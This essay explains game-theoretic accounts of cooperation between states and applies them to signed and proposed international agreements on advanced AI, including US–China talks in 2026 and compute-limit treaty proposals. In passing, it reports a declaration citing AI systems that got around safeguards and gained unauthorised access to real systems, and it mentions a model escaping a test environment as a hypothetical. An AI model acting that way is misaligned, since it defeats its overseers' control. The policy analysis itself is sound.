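# How states cooperate without a world government, and what that means for agreements on advanced AI

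## Cooperation between states that have no common government

One of the oldest questions in the study of international relations is how states keep agreements that nobody can force them to keep. Inside a country, someone who breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can enforce the court's ruling. States also have courts, such as the International Court of Justice, but no police force to enforce their rulings. Political scientists use the word "anarchy" for this lack of a common government above states. The term does not imply disorder, since airliners cross borders all day in this system, nearly always without incident.

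Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that anarchy, the absence of a common government, has produced wars as well as great-power concerts, arms races as well as arms control, and trade wars as well as tariff truces. Because anarchy is present in every case, it cannot alone explain why some rivals keep agreements for years and others never reach one. The theory of cooperation under anarchy is an attempt to predict which rivals will cooperate, without relying on goodwill. Oye and his co-authors assumed that states are self-interested and saw little chance of an escape from anarchy.

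The question now also arises for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. A government considering whether to restrain its own developers has to guess what a rival government will do, and no third party can guarantee the rival's promise. Scholars developed the theory by studying missiles, tariffs and currencies, so how much of it applies to AI is an open question.

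### Harmony, cooperation and discord

*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) defines cooperation as governments adjusting their behaviour to what other governments want, or to what they expect the others to want. This is narrower than the everyday sense of getting along.

The definition distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. Suppose each government pursues its own interests and ignores the others. If the resulting policies happen to help the others reach their goals, the situation is harmony, and no government has to change anything. If the policies get in each other's way, governments may try to adjust them. They have cooperated if the adjustment succeeds. If they don't try, or if they try and fail, the result is discord.

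Cooperation therefore happens only where interests partly clash, and it need not be friendly. Keohane allowed for adjustment that one government obtains by threatening another or presenting it with a fait accompli, and he did not require the parties to gain equally.

Trade shows why the distinction matters. Keohane argued that countries usually start in discord, even when they are friendly and would all gain from open trade. An economist might expect harmony because consumers get cheaper goods and exporters get bigger markets. But imports also hurt particular industries, which lobby for protection that shifts the cost of adjustment onto foreigners. Countries have to negotiate to resolve the resulting discord.

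A state defects when it breaks a cooperative course of action or refuses it in the first place. It would defect from a tariff agreement by raising its tariffs, and from an AI agreement by advancing its AI while the others hold back. States often disagree about what counts as defection, and a state cannot respond to it reliably if the two sides define it differently. Oye noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would violate the terms of their détente in the 1970s.

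### Four games

Game theory strips such situations down to two players with two choices each, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). That leaves four possible outcomes, which the literature labels from one state's point of view with its own move first:

- **CC**: both cooperate.
- **DC**: it defects while the other cooperates.
- **DD**: both defect.
- **CD**: it cooperates while the other defects.

When the states meet just once, only how each ranks the four outcomes matters. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the first number in each cell is state A's.

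Oye gave two tests for whether a situation poses a problem of cooperation. Both sides must prefer mutual cooperation (CC) to mutual defection (DD), or they have nothing to gain together. They must also prefer defecting while the other cooperates (DC) to cooperating while the other defects (CD), or they have no reason to cheat and will cooperate unprompted, which is harmony.

**Prisoners' Dilemma** (DC > CC > DD > CD)

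| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent one gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect is better off informing, whatever the other does. In a single round, both therefore inform, although both would have preferred the outcome in which both stay silent.

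**Stag Hunt** (CC > DC > DD > CD)

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a group of hunters has surrounded a stag and will eat well if all of them hold their places. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal, but the stag escapes and the others get nothing. If everyone chases rabbits, each has only some chance of catching one. No hunter gains by leaving while the others stay, so they cooperate if each trusts the others to do the same. Without that trust, they chase rabbits.

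Scholars disagree about how serious this problem is. Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the period, used Rousseau's parable to show that common interests do not produce cooperation under anarchy. Oye pointed out that Rousseau meant it to show that people could cooperate. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, saw hardly any problem, because once each side knows the other's preferences, both will settle on the outcome they like best. A treaty, such as an extradition treaty, can then at most supply reassurance. Stein's argument holds when states know each other's preferences, but rivals often lack that knowledge.

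**Chicken** (DC > CC > CD > DD)

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. The game therefore predicts brinkmanship, in which each side holds its course for as long as it thinks the other will give way, and a misjudgement can be disastrous.

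**Deadlock** (DC > DD > CC > CD)

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

When two states both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, both defect and neither regrets it. If Washington and Moscow had each preferred an arms race to arms control, no negotiator could have found a deal. Even one side with that preference would have been enough to block agreement.

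Deadlock gets less attention than the other games because it is simple, but it may be the one to check for first. Oye passed on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, which he compared to the rule that medical students who hear hoofbeats should think of horses before zebras. An analyst who sees conflict should first ask whether the parties have any common interest, and only then ask why they failed to realise it. A one-round Prisoners' Dilemma and a Deadlock both end in mutual defection, so an observer who watches two governments race cannot tell from the race alone which game they are in. The difference matters for policy because better inspections might help two governments escape a Prisoners' Dilemma, but would not help if the governments prefer to race.

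States' rankings of the possible outcomes can change. A Prisoners' Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt if each side comes to value mutual restraint more than exploiting the other. States sometimes change their own payoffs deliberately. A government that stations troops on an ally's exposed frontier makes abandoning that ally more damaging to itself, so its promise to defend the ally becomes easier to believe. Oye observed that this also makes it easier for the ally to exploit that government.

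### Coordination and collaboration

Sometimes nobody has a reason to cheat, but the parties still have to agree on something. For example, two countries choosing a railway gauge want trains to run across the border, but neither cares which gauge they use. In the table, 1 marks a good outcome and 0 a bad one.

| | B builds narrow | B builds broad |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds narrow** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
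| **A builds broad** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing a railway gauge is a pure coordination game. If two neighboring countries can choose between two gauges, either gauge works as long as both countries use it, and the only danger is that they choose different ones. Once they have settled on a gauge, a country that lays different track prevents its own trains from crossing the border.

Stein generalized this contrast. In what he called a dilemma of common interests, states want to reach an outcome that each then has a reason to abandon. The Prisoners' Dilemma is the standard example. These states need to collaborate through a formal agreement, with some means to detect cheating and secure compliance. In a dilemma of common aversions, states only want to avoid a particular bad outcome, such as incompatible railway track or a mid-air collision. A convention is enough to provide the coordination they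 need.

His book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) has examples of both. Under international civil aviation rules, flight control centres must have enough English speakers on duty to direct any pilot who does not know the local language. Pilots need to be understood, so nobody has to look for secret violations. Under the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, each side had a reason to build beyond the limits. The texts therefore had to define cheating, make sure the other side could observe it, and set monitoring procedures. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided up a market among exporters, needed extensive enforcement provisions for the same reason.

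Stein called coordination self-enforcing in the strict sense that a defector suffers at once from its own act, without anyone having to retaliate. An arms treaty that holds because each side fears the other's response is not self-enforcing in this sense. He also observed that states cheat on collaboration agreements in secret, whereas a state that breaks a coordination agreement gains nothing from secrecy and does so openly, to push the others towards an arrangement it prefers.

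States often agree that they need a standard but disagree about which one. Similarly, two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. They could adopt a neutral rule, such as priority for the car on the right, or a rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, which Stein called "coordination for the powerful." Either rule would prevent crashes, but only the first would seem fair to Volkswagen drivers.

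A problem can also change from one kind to the other. For a long time countries shared radio frequencies with little trouble by registering the ones they used and avoiding each other's. As the number of states grew and the spectrum filled up, some newer states could not get on the air at all. In Stein's account, those states came to prefer jamming to not broadcasting, and called for planned allocation in place of first come, first served. Chicken has elements of both kinds of problem from the start. Its players can coordinate on one side giving way or collaborate on both giving way, but collaboration needs assurances against cheating.

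In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticised scholars for treating the Prisoners' Dilemma as if it were the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with a more general coordination game, varying the number of strategies, rounds and players, and the distribution of power among the players. He found that the two games have different implications for how institutionalised, stable and adaptable an international arrangement will be, and for the role a dominant state plays in it. Snidal wanted the coordination model to supplement the Prisoners' Dilemma.

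Agreements on AI could involve both kinds of problem. Agreeing on a shared unit for measuring the compute in a training run would be something like agreeing on a railway gauge, while agreeing on a ceiling for that compute would be much more like SALT.

### International regimes

In trade, arms control and the treatment of diplomats, states usually negotiate within standing arrangements, which political scientists call international regimes, rather than starting each bargain from nothing. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) gave the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge in one issue area. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, such as the duty to treat every trading partner as well as the most favoured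 one. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, and decision procedures are the practices states use to make and carry out joint choices.

Separating these four helps to show whether a regime has changed or ended. A regime survives when states rewrite its rules, but it disappears or is replaced if they abandon its principles and norms. Krasner used diplomatic immunity to illustrate the difference. Governments that bug embassies weaken the regime that protects envoys, but they do it secretly, which suggests that they still accept its basic norms. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, Iran was openly challenging the regime.

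A regime is also more than a single agreement. Agreements can be one-off, and regimes exist partly to make them easier to reach. Krasner held that a regime requires some sense of general obligation beyond short-run advantage. By that standard, the restraints both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, were not a regime, because they rested on calculations that could change from one month to the next. Stein disagreed; he thought regimes could do without principles and gave the oil cartel OPEC as an example. His test was whether states had stopped deciding independently and begun to decide jointly, which rules out an arms race, however regular.

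Strange (1982), in *Cave! Hic Dragones*, called regime theory a passing fad and criticised it as imprecise, biased in its values, too static and too centred on states. Her underlying claim, which Krasner quoted, was that the arrangements scholars call regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived interests shift. At the other extreme, some contributors to the same debate saw a regime in any lasting pattern of behaviour, which makes the term too broad to explain much. Most took a middle position, that regimes can change what states do, but only where acting separately would leave all the states worse off than they could be by coordinating.

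Krasner accepted that regimes have no place where each state cares only about how far ahead of the others it is. Rivalry comes closest to that in security affairs, and he cited Robert Jervis on how few regimes existed there. If governments see frontier AI mainly as a contest for power over each other, the scarcity of security regimes is a discouraging precedent for AI agreements.

### Where the theory came from

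The idea that enemies can have common interests is older than the formal theory. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) contains the definition of arms control that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) describes as the most widely used. They wrote that the relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition." Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, made the link to game theory explicit, using the Prisoners' Dilemma to work out when the fear that one state's defences arouse in another is less of an obstacle to cooperation. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little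 by exploiting others, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

The main works then appeared within about four years. In spring 1982, the journal *International Organization* published the special issue on regimes that Krasner edited, which included Stein's article. Two books followed in 1984. Keohane's *After Hegemony* examined whether cooperation among the rich economies could outlast American dominance, and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* examined how cooperation can arise among egoists who meet repeatedly. In October 1985, the journal *World Politics* ran a symposium that applied one framework to both security and economics. Its cases ranged from the outbreak of the First World War to trade wars and bankers rescheduling government debts.

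Oye's introduction to the symposium set out three conditions that make cooperation more or less likely:

- **Mutual interest.** The more both sides gain from CC over DD, and the less a defector gains from DC over CD, the better the odds.
- **The shadow of the future.** This is the weight that later payoffs carry in a present decision. States that expect to deal with each other again have something to lose by cheating now.
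- **The number of players.** Cooperation gets harder as more states have to take part.

Governments can try to change all three, and Oye treated them as targets for strategy as much as explanations.

Stein objected early on to the condition about the future, doubting that repetition would do much in international politics without a formal agreement. States can be destroyed, so they cannot assume that the game will go on indefinitely, and the stakes are often high enough that fear of exploitation keeps them from cooperating. Oye thought states commonly expected to deal with each other again, but he added the harder requirement that no single round greatly change the payoffs in later ones. Ordinary military budgets roughly meet this requirement, but a surprise attack that could cripple the other side does not, so a state considering one is in something close to a single-round game.

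The symposium's closing essay, Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, built on the three conditions. Negotiations on one issue affect negotiations on others, and whether reciprocity works depends partly on those links and on the institutions in which states bargain. Axelrod and Keohane also concluded that perceptions always matter and often decide the outcome. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race if each believes that the other would rather win.

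## Agreements on AI, signed and proposed

Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations on AI, a human rights convention and a treaty that founds an international organisation. None of these limits the capability of the models that a country's developers may train. Researchers have drafted agreements that would set such limits, but no government has signed one.

The table compares five of the agreements that governments have signed or announced.

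| Agreement | Parties | Promise | Check on compliance | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Work together to identify the risks of frontier AI | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US, but not China | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies; reports to a conference of the parties | Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means |
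| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Exchange views on risks and benefits; open a channel for AI incidents | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China | In the American account, keep humans involved in military decisions | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Shared evaluation methods, disclosure of risks, means of shutting models down, incident reports | National authorities; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | None |

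If a government broke one of these promises, the others would decide how to respond, and in most cases they have no agreed way of finding out about a breach.

### Summits, a convention and two clubs

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and persuaded the United States and China to sign its declaration, which committed them to little beyond studying the risks together. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further than any government had. They promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own levels and largely judges for itself whether its models have reached them.

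At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement that China and dozens of other countries accepted. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks the summits suffered as more governments took an interest in AI. Those governments stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety, and France then dropped it. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026.

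The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the summit declarations, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. It applies to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them, while each state chooses how to deal with other private companies. National defence falls outside the convention, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a secret military training run would not breach it.

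China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to establish it. They include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as offering the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies do not dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not be used to deny countries technology.

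In November, the United States agreed with eight partners to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

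President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American account uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese account uses AI, because Trump dislikes the term AI. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

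Neither government explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would have to tell the other. The governments might use the channel whenever a model escapes from a laboratory's test environment, or only when a model damages something in the other country. Until they settle that, each will find it hard to interpret the other's silence.

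They met again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of this meeting differ more. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump spoke afterwards of "minimum guardrails" and said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

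Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, giving two versions of the promise in remarks reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first, humans would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes." The second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An automated air-defence battery that fires on an incoming drone would violate the first version but probably not the second.

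Voice of America reported in November that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. A week after Bessent spoke, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, could still find no explanation from either side of how it would work. It is less well documented than an earlier, narrower understanding. When President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

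Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Paris Call and the plans for a wider framework

Other governments have tried to act without the two leading powers. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland published. They cited AI systems that had got around safeguards in testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

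A 21st country had joined by the next day, but *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent.

France, Japan and Britain signed the Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November. The list of signatories was still changing as governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

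The wording also changed. In the Canadian version, the signatories want quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version also lists verification, but does not specify who would verify what.

In the Paris Call, governments promise to work on common evaluation methods, to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that currently allows no outside evaluation could argue that it already complies.

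Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA criticized the text as too weak. The criticism is fair, since the signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

Two further plans would bring in more countries. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, which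 gives the Compact a better starting point than the Paris Call. The Compact has no text yet, so it is too early to know whether "independent checks" would mean inspections or something much looser.

### Proposals that would set limits

Researchers outside government have proposed much more. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A, in which the United States and China hold a verified pause in AI development from 2035 to 2040.

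Preparation for such a pause has to start well before it begins. The two governments first have to agree on which activities will stop and which may continue. They then need a count of each other's compute, and monitoring that already works on the day the pause begins, because neither could trust a baseline that the other declared afterwards. During the pause, each has to make its own companies comply as well as monitor the other side. They also need terms for restarting, or each will be tempted to restart a little early. Americans will elect a president in 2028 and 2032, before the pause begins, and again in 2036, during it, and each new president would have to uphold the deal.

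The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, would not wait so long. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts dangerous advances and leaves existing AI applications available. The agreement would work as follows:

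- **The limit.** Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Common estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about twenty times higher.
- **The check.** Members would track AI chips and monitor how their owners use them. Even fairly small clusters would come under monitoring.
- **Research.** Members would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
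- **A breach.** Members could take protective action against a state that pressed ahead, up to sabotaging or destroying its AI hardware.

This is the only proposal here that details what would follow a breach, which could include an attack on another country's data centres. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a far smaller start. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council for fast, shared reporting of incidents. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also outlined legislation to pace the leading developers.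 Such a law binds companies within one country's reach, and a rival country's companies would follow it only if their own government adopted something similar.

Many other proposals copy an existing organisation. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by function. Comparisons to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN are especially common in public debate.

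The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested something similar for the most advanced AI. Developers would keep building their own models, but any project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. The comparison is weakest on enforcement. When the IAEA's board finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves.

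CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a joint research centre that European states fund together. In an AI version, countries would pool their frontier research and so have less reason to race. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) takes the idea furthest, proposing a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and a ban on such work everywhere else. Governments show little sign of moving that way. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced EFAI, a European public-private research venture. The title of the announcement (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026) describes its purpose as "sovereign AI research", which suggests that Europe wants its own capacity.

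A more modest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to establish what scientists know without telling governments what to do. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI. One critic in the review objected that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and that scientists agree much less about some of the risks of AI.

All these models are subject to the review's caution that proposals copying organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much international politics has changed since. States now tend to extend or adapt the institutions they have, and the United States in particular has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. The agreements of autumn 2026 fit this pattern.

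### The dispute over what is politically possible

Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, concluded that binding coordination on AI looked "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions." It argues that, of the two leading powers, the United States would gain little from a treaty that limited its freedom to act, because it can already regulate its own companies. It also argues that China cannot accept the inspections needed to enforce a treaty, because they would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

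The institute also doubts that willing governments could police their own developers. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly depend on what developers tell them. If governments cannot agree on what AI systems can do, they will not agree on whether someone has broken the rules.

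Leicht draws a similar conclusion from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race continued for years after the First World War, at great cost to the victors and despite good arguments against it. It ended when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht sees no comparable pressure on today's AI powers. He also sees little chance that anyone else could apply it, because middle powers have no leverage over the United States and China, which would suspect them of using safety rules to catch up.

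Leicht also objects that treaties take years to negotiate, while governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue. When AI became politically important, more senior people took over, reopened the compromises and nearly caused the legislation to fail. A global treaty could be disrupted in the same way each time a major government noticed a new effect of AI. This is a serious objection to any plan whose central step is nine years away.

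He therefore expects narrow deals that governments make in a hurry after something has gone wrong, like the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. That agreement dealt with one risk from one country, and both China and Russia backed it. He acknowledges that it did not last. He advises preparing short, modular proposals in advance, so that leaders at a crisis meeting can take the parts they want.

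Leicht and Chatham House both wrote before the talks of autumn 2026, and parts of their case now look wrong. Chatham House described discussions on global AI governance as being at a standstill, but some months later the United States proposed the incident channel to China. The institute also expected companies to resist costly rules, yet the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the Security Council to ask for shared rules. Roytburg pointed out that a few well-funded companies could meet such rules most easily. Leicht thought Washington wanted nothing from other countries on AI except concessions on other matters, but he left room for bilateral deal-making, which fairly describes what followed.

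Others see the talks themselves as progress. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". He points to the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms that came out of the September summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. This is compatible with Leicht's view, since officials who already know each other are better placed to use plans prepared in advance.

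There is now more room for agreement on AI, but only for certain kinds of agreement. Since September, governments have agreed to exchange views, report incidents and affirm that humans should stay in control, but none has accepted a limit on its own developers in return for a limit on a rival's. Two days before receiving Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is." He added that China's position was the same.

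Inspections may determine whether the opening widens. If governments could confirm compliance by monitoring chips, without seeing anyone's model weights, the objection that Chatham House attributes to China would be much weaker. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on the technical side of verification, but he doubts that it will satisfy governments that guard their leading models so closely.

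## When mutual restraint is worth more than racing

Whether the United States and China could agree to restrain AI depends first on how each values the four outcomes, the condition Oye called mutual interest. Political scientists have studied what makes states value restraint mostly through the history of weapons. In the past decade, researchers have also modeled the payoffs of a race to advanced AI, and they disagree about which game describes it.

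### The security dilemma

A navy or a missile that makes one state safer usually makes another less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. A person can guard against burglars by putting bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such an option. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis gave the example of the British navy before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its sea lanes open, but that fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, recognised the threat from Germany's fleet but not the threat Britain's fleet posed to Germany. He told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin."

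Jervis also quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. He thought this was still much better than letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. He never mentioned mutual restraint (CC), in which neither country would build, and without that option racing was bound to look best.

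The dilemma is worse for some states than others. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited (CD) drives it most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolution would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.

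People can disagree about how much a country would lose if its rival took the lead. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead in developing it. The programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain." Much of the present argument about AI is also about how much a country would lose by falling behind.

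A government can change its rival's payoffs as well as its own. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because the Soviets would then have less reason to fear a first strike. Governments can also split one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much from a single defection. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies will find it easier to cooperate on safety under much the same conditions that Jervis set out for states.

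### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

Jervis then asked when one state's security really does come at another's expense. His answer depends on two variables.

The first is the offence–defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance affects arms races, because a state must outspend its rival if a dollar of defence cannot offset a dollar of attack. It also affects crises, because a state that expects to do better by striking first has a reason not to wait.

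The other variable is whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by buying offensive ones. The two variables combine to give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
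| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history resembled the top right of the table, and Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Technology can move states from one world to another. Land-based missiles could destroy either cities or the other side's missiles, so each side had to worry about how many the other built. Submarine-based missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and the missiles were little help in finding enemy submarines. So two states that relied on them could each build as many as they liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

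Advanced AI belongs in the most dangerous world if its first owner could use it to disarm everyone else, especially since a hospital and an army can use the same model. If a country several months behind could still defend itself, defence would have the advantage, and governments could safely wait and see.

### July 1914

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between offense and defense, and they can be badly wrong. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argued that such a mistake was a principal cause of the war. Machine guns, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, yet every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

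Some of the reasoning was very poor. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns favour the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for the defenders being in a trench while the attackers cross open ground.

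The belief that conquest was easy made speed seem vital, because even a small head start could appear to decide a great deal. According to Van Evera, the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can mobilise or attack, how far moving first would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. He classed Russia's mobilisations in 1914 as attempts to get ahead of an enemy mobilisation. Germany apparently attacked the Belgian city of Liège to get there before its defences were ready.

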